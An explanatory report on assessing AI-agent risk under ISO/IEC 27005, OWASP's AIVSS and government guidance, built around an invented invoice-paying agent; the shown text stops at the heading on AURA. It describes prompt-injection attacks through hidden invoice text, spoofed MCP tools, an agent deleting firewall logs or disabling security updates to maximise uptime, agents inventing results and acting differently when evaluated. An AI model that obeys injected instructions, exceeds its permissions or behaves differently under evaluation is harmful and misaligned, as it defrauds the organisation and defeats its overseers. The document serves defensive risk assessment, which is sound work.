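# AI agents in risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27005 and enterprise risk frameworks

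## What the risk frameworks require and what an AI agent is

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation protects its information and checks that the protection works. A company with an ISMS records what it needs to protect, judges what could go wrong, chooses measures against it, and repeats the process when circumstances change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for this work, mostly jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the work on risk is based on three of them.

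An organisation that wants its information security management system (ISMS) certified must meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, which include planning for risks (clause 6.1), assessing them (8.2) and treating them (8.3). ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO, 2022), explains how to do this, but it contains guidance, not requirements. ISO 31000 is the most general of the three and covers every kind of risk, from currency losses to factory fires. On its catalogue page, ISO (2022) presents ISO/IEC 27005 as an adaptation of ISO 31000 to information security, and most of the definitions in the 2022 text come from ISO 31000 or an older ISO glossary, Guide 73.

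Because ISO/IEC 27005 is guidance, a company that finds its method inadequate for AI agents can adapt it or use another and keep its certificate, as long as it still meets ISO/IEC 27001. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27005*, a commentary by a security consultancy, argues for using the guidance even without ISO/IEC 27001.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the fourth, was published in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, according to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, an article by the training and certification body PECB, so a review would be due in 2027. The Japanese institute JIPDEC (2025), reporting on the responsible working group's September 2025 meeting, wrote that no revision was under way and none was expected by March 2026. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute has since listed a preliminary work item, the first step towards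 a revision, at stage 00.00, "Proposal for new project received", dated 9 July 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC PWI 27005*, 2026). The entry repeats the scope of the 2022 edition and does not indicate whether the next one will cover AI agents.

### The vocabulary

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 27005 defines the standard's terms, and these definitions matter more now that ISO/IEC 27000, the family's overview standard, defines fewer. ISO/IEC 27000 once defined 77 terms, and its sixth edition keeps 12, according to IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026).

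ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broad enough to include good surprises, and IsecT calls the definition "somewhat unhelpful". The notes beneath it are narrower. They add that information security risks usually have a negative effect and can be thought of as the potential for threats to exploit vulnerabilities and so harm the organisation. An ordinary example without AI helps explain the remaining terms. A fraudster sends a payments clerk a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account. The clerk updates the record, and the next payment goes to the fraudster.

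| Term | Meaning in clause 3 | In the forged-letter case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | An element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | The fraudster |
| Threat | A potential cause of a security incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation | Forged letters about bank details |
| Vulnerability | A weakness of an asset or control that opens the way to a harmful event | Nobody rings the supplier to confirm |
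| Event | An occurrence, or a change in a set of circumstances | The clerk changes the bank details |
| Impact (ISO: consequence) | The outcome of an event, as it affects objectives | The money is gone and the company still owes the supplier |
| Risk scenario | The sequence or combination of events from the first cause to the unwanted consequence | The whole story, from letter to lost payment |
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening | "Possible within five years" |
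| Level of risk | The significance of a risk, from impact and likelihood combined | "Medium" |
| Control | A measure that maintains or modifies risk | A call to the supplier on a known number |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after treatment | A fraudster who controls the phone line too |
| Risk owner | The person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk | The head of finance |

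The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 uses "consequence" where the 2018 edition used "impact", a change PECB attributes to alignment with ISO 31000. "Impact" remains common in companies' own scales and means the same thing. "Likelihood" is deliberately broad. It can be a word, a rating, a probability or a frequency over some period, and it can be based on measurement or judgement. ISO notes that English speakers tend to interpret "probability" as a mathematical term, so it chose "likelihood" instead.

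### The process

Assessors first establish the context, which is the set of external and internal factors that affect the organisation's objectives. External factors include laws, markets, contracts and dependence on other firms' networks, while internal factors include strategy, structure, systems and culture. The organisation uses this context to set its risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging whether a risk is significant. In practice, these are scales for likelihood and impact, plus a threshold above which the organisation will act on a risk. The threshold reflects the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk it is willing to pursue or retain.

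Small choices about risk scales have large effects later. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices* advises agencies to match the likelihood scale to the life of their systems. For example, an agency that replaces its systems every five years would consider what could happen within five years. The guidance also warns that a risk with the lowest likelihood has to be acceptable even at the highest impact. Otherwise, every activity whose worst case has an impact of 5 out of 5 falls outside the organisation's risk appetite, however unlikely that worst case is.

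The next step is risk identification, which involves finding, recognising and describing the risks and naming an owner for each. The 2018 edition listed what to identify (assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences). The 2022 edition replaces the list with two approaches.

The event-based approach starts from the organisation's objectives. Assessors ask who or what could defeat those objectives, what such a party would want, and which of the organisation's partners and dependencies it would go through. The results are strategic scenarios, such as "a criminal diverts our supplier payments". This can be quick because assessors don't have to list every server first, and it shows how bad an outcome would be. For example, EBIOS Risk Manager, a method from the French national cybersecurity agency, starts from the organisation's main missions and works down through five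 workshops. The agency states that the method conforms to ISO/IEC 27005:2022 (ANSSI, 2024).

In the asset-based approach, the assessors list assets such as the supplier database, the mailbox and the payment system, then work out which threats each one faces and where it is weak. The resulting operational scenarios include details that the strategic ones lack, such as a mailbox that accepts mail from anyone or a screen that lets one person change an account number. According to PECB, assessors learn about impact from events, and about likelihood and useful treatments from assets. By that account an organisation needs some of both approaches, because the level of risk depends on both impact and likelihood. IsecT adds two more approaches, one that starts from scenarios and one that starts from a list of controls, and admits that doing all four may be costly.

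The choice of people for the assessment team matters at least as much as the approach. *Operationalising Information Security Management* (2026) describes a twelve-step assessment at a financial-technology company. The team consists of the information security official, the head of IT, someone from IT operations and someone from IT audit. Such a team will know the weaknesses of the servers, but it has no one from the departments that pay suppliers, where people would know how a forged letter gets through.

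Analysis then determines the level of risk. PECB lists qualitative techniques, which use words, quantitative techniques, which use measures such as yearly frequency and financial loss, and semiquantitative techniques, new in 2022, which use numbers to stand for the words. The definition combines impact and likelihood but doesn't specify a formula. Many organisations use a five-by-five matrix and often multiply the two scores. Suppose a company gives the forged letter a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4. The level is then 3 × 4 = 12 out of a possible 25. If the company accepts levels up to 9, the risk needs treatment. Requiring staff to ring the supplier might reduce the likelihood to 2 and the residual level to 8, which the company can accept.

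These scores rank risks but do not measure their size, so a risk scored 12 is not twice as bad as one scored 6. Not all companies compute the scores the same way. The financial-technology firm treats a score of 1 to 19 as negligible and within its appetite, and allows 12 months for the response. It treats a score of 20 to 39 as minor and within its tolerance, and allows six months. Two five-point ratings multiply to 25 at most, so the firm's score must include another factor, probably the value of the asset, which the firm also considers when it rates impact.

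During evaluation, assessors compare the risk levels with the criteria and rank the risks by priority. The process then reaches its first decision point. Treatment follows if the assessment gives enough information to choose sensible measures; otherwise, the assessors repeat the assessment with a different scope, more expertise or better data.

ISO offers six options for treating information security risks. The organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity, remove the risk source, change the likelihood, change the impact, share the risk through insurance or contracts, or retain it by informed decision. ISO 31000 adds a seventh, taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, which ISO/IEC 27005 leaves to general risk management. IsecT complains that the clause on treatment focuses on controls and barely mentions the other options. For an AI agent this neglect could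 be costly, because avoiding the risk, by not deploying the agent or not giving it a certain task, is often the cheapest option. Once the organisation has chosen its controls, it checks them against those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 and writes a Statement of Applicability, which gives the reasons for including or excluding each Annex A control.

The second decision point is whether the residual risk is acceptable. Until 2018 acceptance was a separate stage. In the 2022 edition it is only this decision after treatment, though the risk owner must still approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. At the financial-technology firm, the team sends the residual risk to the owner, on paper or electronically, and cannot close the assessment without approval. According to a note in clause 3, residual risk can include unidentified risks, so the owner may be accepting risks that nobody knows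 about.

Accepted risks stay under monitoring and review. ISO describes two review cycles. The longer, strategic cycle covers shifts in the organisation's assets, adversaries and aims, and also starts when something major changes. In the shorter, operational cycle, assessors review particular scenarios and their treatments. Clause 5.2 does not set a number of months for either cycle, but the guidance on each activity has a "Trigger" entry on when it should start, for example because of a plan or a change inside or outside the organisation.

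The information security team, the treasurer, the factory manager and the lawyers each have their own list of risks and their own rating scale. An enterprise risk framework, such as that of the American body COSO, gives the whole organisation one risk register and one risk appetite, so that the board can weigh a diverted payment against a currency loss or a fire. Airmic's *Scenario Analysis*, a guide from an association of risk managers, describes a corporate register in which each risk has an owner, the organisation assesses each risk against specific and consistent criteria, and severity follows from likelihood and consequence. A risk that the security team rates 4 for impact may rate 2 on a scale that also covers the loss of a factory.

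### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. The fullest official description for security staff is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Five parts matter for a risk assessment.

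The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce more. By itself, it cannot change anything outside its own output. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Memory is stored material, such as notes and the results of earlier work, that the software feeds back to the model. Access rights determine what the tools may access and under whose account. Triggers are the conditions that start the agent (the "Trigger" entries in ISO/IEC 27005 use the word in a different sense).

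When a trigger fires, the software gives the model its standing instructions, the goal, the new input and any useful information from memory. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The software runs the tool with the agent's access rights and adds the result to the model's input, which the model then uses to choose the next step. This continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or the software stops it. No one sets the order of the steps in advance. If the goal is vague, such as "keep the supplier records up to date", the agent also has to work out what that involves each time it runs.

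The loop is vulnerable because the model receives the organisation's instructions and outside material in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker who knows the agent's email address can do this without a password.

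An unprompted action is one that the agent starts because of a timer, an event or its own plan, without a person asking for it. For example, the agent may run every hour or when a new file appears in a folder. It may also decide during one task that another is necessary and carry it out. Some agents also create other agents to do parts of the work. The agencies describe such systems as intended to run without continuous human intervention, although a person typically designs and configures them.

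An AI agent can start work without being asked, as ordinary software does, and has some of a clerk's freedom to choose what to do. Information security has dealt with software that runs unprompted for decades. A payroll program, for example, runs at the end of each month, but it takes the same steps every time, and an auditor can read them in the code before the first run. The clerk in the forged-letter case chose what to do, but worked at human speed, in response to a request and with a manager nearby.

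### The invoice agent

The invoice agent is an invented example, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. It does the work of the clerk who received the forged letter.

The agent checks a mailbox where suppliers send invoices every 15 minutes, without being asked. It reads what has arrived, compares it with the supplier records and arranges payment. It handles 100,000 invoices a year at 50 an hour, which takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days. The average invoice is for €3,000. The agent can change suppliers' bank details, and it pays up to €10,000 without approval.

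On these figures, the agent handles 12 or 13 invoices, worth about €37,500, between one check and the next. That amounts to €150,000 an hour, €1.2 million a working day and €300 million a year. The approval limit is more than three times the average invoice, so most payments will probably fall below it. Because the limit applies to each payment separately, a hundred wrong payments of €3,000 would not trigger it. The mailbox must accept outside mail so that suppliers can write to it. Anyone who can write to it can therefore send text to a model that can change a bank account number and then pay into that account.

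The agencies' guidance contains a similar scenario. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name. This scenario is also hypothetical, so it shows how harm could occur but not how often it does. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the invoice agent as described. A company that still wants to deploy it needs a way to assess it, and there are three views on how to do so.

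The first view is that the existing ISO/IEC 27005 method is enough if assessors properly describe the agent's tools, access rights and triggers. The second is that ordinary likelihood and impact ratings miss what sets agents apart, so organisations should add scores for properties such as autonomy, tools and access. The third is that ratings do not suit agents, and that organisations should replace them with estimates of financial loss or with hazard analysis, an engineering method that traces how a system's own control decisions can lead to harm.

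## First view: the existing method is enough if the agent is described properly

Supporters of the existing method point out that an agent is software on a server that reaches other systems over a network and logs in with an account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same threats. If so, a security team already has most of what it needs, because it knows how to list an account's rights, remove some of them, and log what the account does.

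Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an opinion article in the trade press, bases its case on identity. It advises security teams to ask who owns each agent, why it exists, which systems it can access and when it should be retired. Careful teams already ask these questions about service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. An agent that can start transactions should get the same scrutiny as a highly privileged user. The article concerns NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, so it supports the general idea rather than ISO/IEC 27005 in particular. It also recommends judging an agent's risk by its autonomy, the breadth of its permissions and the sensitivity of its data, which comes close to the second view.

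ISO/IEC 27005 doesn't depend on any technology. ISO offers it to all organisations "regardless of type, size or sector", and no heading in its table of contents names a kind of system. Clause 6.5 covers the choice of an appropriate method, and the techniques in Annex A are only examples. If an agent replaces the clerk in the forged-letter case, the fraudster is still the risk source, the missing phone call to the supplier is still the vulnerability, and the lost payment is still the impact. Only the event differs, because the agent now changes the account number.

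The most practical argument is that a separate process for agents would divide responsibility for a single scenario. Suppose the company gave its AI team such a process. An email with a hidden instruction passes through the mail filter, which IT operations runs, then the agent, then the payment system, which belongs to finance. Each department would record a third of the scenario. The cheapest control, a call to the supplier, belongs to finance, and the AI team might never think of it. Two processes can also set different thresholds, so that the company accepts a €1 million loss in one register and rejects it in the other. The six agencies observe that information flows continuously between AI and other systems, which makes it hard to separate AI risks from the rest.

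### The guidance of the six agencies

The most authoritative support for this view comes from governments. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies, including itself. The first recommendation in its notice is to align agent risk management with existing cyber security frameworks.

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against treating AI security as a "separate or standalone discipline". They argue that an organisation can use its existing framework to apply proven principles, such as tight control of identities and access, continuous monitoring, and defence in depth (overlapping controls, so that the failure of one doesn't leave the system unprotected). They consider this especially important for agents, whose autonomy and complexity can amplify ordinary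 cyber risks. The guidance doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27005 or provide rating scales, but assessors can use it as a list of what to look for, divided into five categories.

Privilege risks come from overly broad rights, as when an attacker exploits the procurement agent through a minor tool. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few rights gets a trusted party with many rights to act on its behalf.

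Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make before the agent runs. In the agencies' example, a company's agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm without reviewing the access it needs, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use the stored permissions to reach account management functions. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then reach those that handle billing and refunds.

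The category of behaviour risks covers agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The agent's broad write access contributes to this as much as its behaviour does. Behaviour is more clearly the cause in another example, where an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. No attacker is involved, and the agent may have stayed within its permissions.

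Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them replan and hand tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One selects a malicious tool, whose instructions spread from agent to agent. Accountability risks concern what happens afterwards. If several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, the company may be unable to tell from scattered logs which agent or design choice caused the error.

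All five examples are hypothetical, and the categories overlap. Much in them is familiar to security teams, because risk registers listed excessive rights, unchecked components and outdated permissions long before AI agents existed. The uptime case fits this pattern least well, since assessors looking for a broken control would find none.

Besides limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, the agencies advise organisations to start small and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work first, including dropping processes of little value. To follow this advice, the company could let the invoice agent prepare payments and have a clerk release each one. Releasing 100,000 payments a year at 30 seconds each would take a clerk about 830 hours. The advice fits the first view, since avoiding a risk is one of ISO's treatment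 options. But it doesn't replace the assessment, because an organisation has to assess a task before it can call it low-risk.

The agencies concede several points that weaken their own recommendation. They write that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". Agents can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, which makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment. Identical prompts can lead to different actions. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, and many evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions. The agencies therefore recommend using the established frameworks alongside system-theoretic analysis, which belongs to the third view.

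A supporter of the first view can reply that these admissions concern the information used in an assessment more than its steps. Assessors never know everything about a new system, and ISO allows for that by noting that residual risk can include unidentified risks. The agencies similarly conclude that, until practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The reply is weaker on unpredictability, because a rating needs some idea of how often an event will happen, and a framework cannot provide that.

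### Agent protocols rated by likelihood and impact

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) already applies the usual method, multiplying likelihood by impact, to agent technology. It rates four protocols, which are sets of rules for how agents exchange messages with tools or with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent pass tasks to another. In Agora, agents negotiate how they will communicate and record the result in shared documents. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identity that needs no central registry.

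The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, followed NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to risk assessment, and describe their approach as conceptually in line with ISO/IEC 27005. They chose twelve weaknesses, four for each of three stages in a protocol's life: creation, operation and update. The weaknesses include missing identity checks at registration, access tokens (digital passes) that remain valid too long, and updates without verification. The researchers assessed the likelihood and impact of each weakness separately in each of four protocols, for a total of 48 assessments.

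Likelihood is high if the protocol lacks an essential safeguard or attackers can exploit it remotely. It is medium if partial safeguards exist or the attack needs a user's participation, and low if access control, isolation and monitoring are strong. High impact includes unauthorised commands across several agents and large-scale financial damage. Medium impact stays within one organisation and is recoverable, while low impact covers minor faults that a rollback repairs at once. With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the products give this matrix:

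| | Likelihood low (1) | Likelihood medium (2) | Likelihood high (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact high (3)** | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |
| **Impact medium (2)** | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| **Impact low (1)** | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |

Anbiaee and colleagues use the product only to find the right cell, not as a measure of risk. An unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance both score 3 and count as medium.

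At the creation stage, MCP and Agora carry the most risk because a component can join without strict proof of identity. A2A ranks in the middle because it authenticates agents with standard tokens but has no global registry to prevent two agents from using the same name. ANP scores low to medium because of its cryptographic identities. During operation, MCP and Agora are again high-risk and A2A is moderate throughout. ANP is mixed because an attack that gets past its strong identity checks can spread through its layers. At the update stage, MCP is high-risk because nothing forces it to cancel old tokens, fix a version or sign updates. Agora is also high-risk because outdated or false negotiation documents can spread through its network, while A2A and ANP contain the damage better. No protocol is low-risk for every weakness. The researchers call the creation stage the most important for security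 but later call the update stage the most crucial, so their ranking of the stages is unclear.

They also tested one weakness with a scenario close to the invoice agent's work. A financial institution's assistant authorises payments through an approved provider's tool, and an attacker offers a tool with the same name on another server. MCP does not tie a tool's name cryptographically to its provider, so the software has to choose between the two. When the software took the first match in the list, it chose the attacker's tool in all 100 runs where that tool was listed first and in none of the 100 where the genuine tool was. When it scored the tools' descriptions against the task, it chose the attacker's tool in all 100 runs because the attacker had added words that suggested trustworthiness. When the descriptions were identical and the software chose at random, it picked the attacker's tool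 in 52 runs.

These figures show that the weakness is real, but not how often it causes harm. The results of 0 and 100 follow from fixed rules, so repeating the runs adds little, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The researchers also put the malicious server among the available ones themselves. Their 48 assessments rely on specifications and expert judgement because the protocols were too new for incident data. The study supports the first view mainly by showing that the ordinary method can distinguish between agent technologies and identify specific repairs, such as tokens that expire. It rates the connections an agent uses but not the choices the agent makes.

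### The invoice agent on five-point scales

In a plain ISO/IEC 27005 assessment, the assessors start by describing the invoice agent. They record the model, its version and who can change it. They list the tools (read mail, look up a supplier, change bank details, pay) and the account each tool uses. They note the 15-minute timer, the mailbox that accepts mail from anyone and the €10,000 limit, and they name the head of finance as risk owner. They miss the worst scenario if they leave out the right to change bank details, and without the timer they may assume that someone is present whenever the agent acts.

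The company uses its existing scales, which are invented here like the agent itself:

| Rating | Likelihood: how often | Impact: money paid out wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 20 years | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 5 to 20 years | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 5 years | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | €1 million to €10 million |
| 5 | More than 10 times a year | Over €10 million |

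The assessors multiply the two ratings to get the level of risk. The company accepts levels up to 9 and treats risks at 10 or above. At 15 or above, it doesn't let the system run until the treatment is in place. A risk with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact has a level of 5, so the scales meet the New Zealand condition that such a risk must be acceptable.

An attacker emails an invoice that appears to come from a supplier and contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the suppliers' account numbers with the attacker's. The agent obeys and pays the next invoices into the attacker's account. An instruction covering all suppliers would divert €1.2 million each working day, so the impact is 4 if the company notices after one to eight working days. The finance department receives 50 forged emails a year, and the assessors assume that the agent would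 obey one in 25. That gives two successful attacks a year, a likelihood of 4 and a risk level of 16, so the agent may not run yet.

**Duplicate payments after an ambiguous error.** For an hour, the payment system carries out payments but returns only the message "request could not be completed". The agent's goal is to get invoices paid, so it pays them again. Paying fifty invoices of €3,000 a second time adds up to €150,000, which is an impact of 3. Seven rounds of repeat payments would exceed €1 million and raise the impact to 4, but the assessors assume fewer. The payment system's log shows four such interruptions in the past year, so the likelihood is 4 and the risk level is 12. The scenario can happen without an attacker, and most of the payments stay below the approval limit.

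**Changed behaviour after a model update.** The supplier replaces the model with a new version. The old version held back invoices that did not match the supplier records, but the new one treats the differences as typing errors and pays. If two invoices in 100 fail to match, the agent makes one wrong payment an hour, or €24,000 a day. The accounts department compares invoices and payments once a month, so it finds the error after 21 working days, when the wrong payments total €504,000. This is an impact of 3. The supplier replaced the model four times last year, and the assessors assume that one replacement in four causes an error like this. The likelihood is therefore 4 and the risk level is 12.

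**Stolen agent credentials.** A thief copies the key that the agent uses to log in to the payment system, and can then use the system directly, faster than the agent's pace of 50 invoices an hour. Overnight, the thief redirects suppliers' accounts and makes 1,100 payments of €9,500, a total of €10.45 million, none of which needs approval. The assessors rate the impact 5. The company has had one theft of a program's key in the past ten years, so they rate the likelihood 2, which gives a risk level of 10. In the protocol study, Anbiaee and colleagues found that MCP tokens rarely expire, which would give a thief more time.

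All four risks need treatment. To treat the risk of hidden instructions, the company stops the agent from changing bank details. A clerk now makes these changes after ringing the supplier on a known number. This follows the agencies' advice that a human should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The company also limits payments to each supplier to €20,000 a day unless a clerk releases the excess. Hidden text might still make the agent overpay, but only into an account on file, so the attacker would have to be a registered supplier. Such a supplier could take at most €420,000 in a month of 21 working days. The company now rates this risk 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact.

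To prevent duplicate payments, ordinary software gives each payment a reference made from the supplier's number and the invoice number. The payment system rejects any payment whose reference it has already processed. After an unclear error, the software also stops the agent and alerts a clerk, in line with the agencies' advice that agents should stop and escalate in uncertain situations. The likelihood falls to 2 and the impact stays at 3.

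The model update is harder to treat. The company negotiates the right to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one on 500 past invoices, including some that do not match the records. It also keeps the old version so that it can switch back. The tests cannot include every kind of mismatch, so the assessors lower the likelihood only to 3. The accounts department now compares invoices and payments every week, which cuts wrong payments from €504,000 to €120,000. Both amounts fall within the same band, so the impact rating stays at 3.

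To guard against theft, the company replaces the permanent key with credentials that expire after an hour, and the payment system limits the agent's account to 50 payments an hour. A thief could then send at most €500,000 before the credentials expire, which the assessors rate as an impact of 3. They lower the likelihood to 1 because the account can no longer change bank details, so the money would go only to registered suppliers.

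| Scenario | Before treatment (likelihood × impact) | Main treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 4 × 4 = 16 | Clerk changes bank details; daily limit per supplier | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Duplicate payments | 4 × 3 = 12 | Unique payment references; stop after unclear errors | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Model update | 4 × 3 = 12 | Fixed version, tests and weekly comparison | 3 × 3 = 9 |
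| Stolen credentials | 2 × 5 = 10 | Hourly credentials and a payment rate limit | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The head of finance can now accept all four residual risks, and the agent may run. The assessment required no new scale, team or register. Its treatments are separation of duties, unique references, testing before updates and short-lived credentials, all of which a security team could have proposed for a conventional payment program.

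### What the ratings assume

Two of the four likelihood ratings come from records, one from the interruptions in the payment system's log and the other from the earlier theft of a key. To use the theft record, the assessors had to assume that thieves will find an agent's key no more attractive than another program's. The other two ratings combine a record with a guess. The company knows how many forged emails it receives, but not how many the agent would obey. If the agent obeyed one in 100 instead of one in 25, an attack would succeed once in two years, the level would be 12, and the agent could have started before treatment. The rating for the model update is even more sensitive to the guess. If one replacement in eight changed the agent's behaviour, instead of one in four, the level would be 9 and the company would have accepted the risk without any tests.

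The assessors also assumed that the ratings would hold until the next review, although the model, the attackers' methods and the mix of invoices can all change before then. They rated each scenario separately and compared each level with the threshold, so they did not assess the combined risk of all four. They assumed that these four scenarios cover the important ways the agent can cause harm, including anything it might do on its own initiative.

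The assessors measured impact only in money, so a duplicate payment that a supplier returns the following week has the same rating as money that a thief has moved abroad. The agent's speed affects the ratings only through the time before someone notices, which the assessors chose themselves: up to eight working days for the hidden instructions, one night for the theft, and a month for the model update.

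The residual ratings depend on the controls working as designed, which includes a clerk still phoning every supplier after a year in which every request was genuine. The assessors listed an attacker, a faulty payment system, a model supplier and a thief as risk sources. They did not list the agent, and whether an agent can be a risk source is disputed.

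## Second view: add scores for autonomy, tools and access

The invoice agent's freedom to act affected its ratings only through the assessors' assumptions. Supporters of the second view want to score that freedom directly. They argue that the same flaw does more harm in a system that can act on it, so the score should rise with what the agent can do.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, illustrates the argument with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input. In its example, the flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10 in a reporting tool that only displays data. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor, so OWASP would raise the severity from high to critical.

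Tools and autonomy add to risk in clear ways. A tool adds to what an attacker can do, and when an agent needs no approval, there is no reviewer who might stop the attack. Memory can prolong an attack, because a false note can mislead the agent long after the attacker has gone. Other properties matter less directly. If nobody can trace an agent's reasoning, a company may take longer to find out why it lost money, though this doesn't in itself make the loss larger.

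### AIVSS, step by step

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for the severity of software flaws. A CVSS assessor first records whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet or only from a nearby network, how difficult that would be, what conditions and access rights it would require, and whether another person would have to be involved. The assessor then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. In version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, the assessor rates these losses twice, once for the flawed system and once for the systems beyond it.

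The answers form a line of code called a vector. Version 0.5 of OWASP's AIVSS explains that experts sorted the possible vectors into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the vector is milder than the worst in its group. The result is low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. This base score describes the flaw but doesn't measure how often attackers will try to use it or what the damage would cost a particular company.

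AIVSS then adds ten amplification factors. The assessor gives each one 0, 0.5 or 1, using a rubric that OWASP includes in version 0.8:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical areas | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority |
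| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language directly drives actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Variation within strict limits | High variation, weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
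| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switches between roles | Takes on roles freely while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

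The ten scores add up to a total between 0 and 10, which enters two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first formula raises the CVSS score by part of the gap between that score and 10. If the factor total is 6, for example, the agent's properties raise the score by up to 60% of the gap. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working method, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often plain text that needs no further engineering, and attackers can use AI to turn a published method into a working attack.

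The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00, so an assessor must demonstrate that controls work before lowering the score. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1. The factors total 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1, which is high. When the uplift exceeds the base score, as it does here, OWASP advises the company to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory first, because repairing the flaw alone would barely lower the score. A security team would not arrive at that treatment from an ordinary severity score.

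Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. VPN Central's later article *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, which covers another OWASP report, still refers to version 0.8.

Version 0.5 used a simpler calculation that averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP weighted the two scores equally because it considered the flaw and the agent around it equally important. Averaging could make a serious flaw look moderate if the agent had few of the ten properties. In one example, a spy plants malicious code in a software library, and the code takes over the agent's host computer at start-up. The CVSS score was 9.3 and the factor total 1.0, so the result after applying the threat multiplier was 5.0.

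In version 0.8, only the mitigation factor can bring the final score below the CVSS score, and the same attack scores 9.7. OWASP also introduced the mitigation factor in this version, cut the multiplier for theoretical attacks from a suggested 0.91 to 0.50, and replaced the factor for goal-driven planning with the one for language.

### AURA: scoring each action

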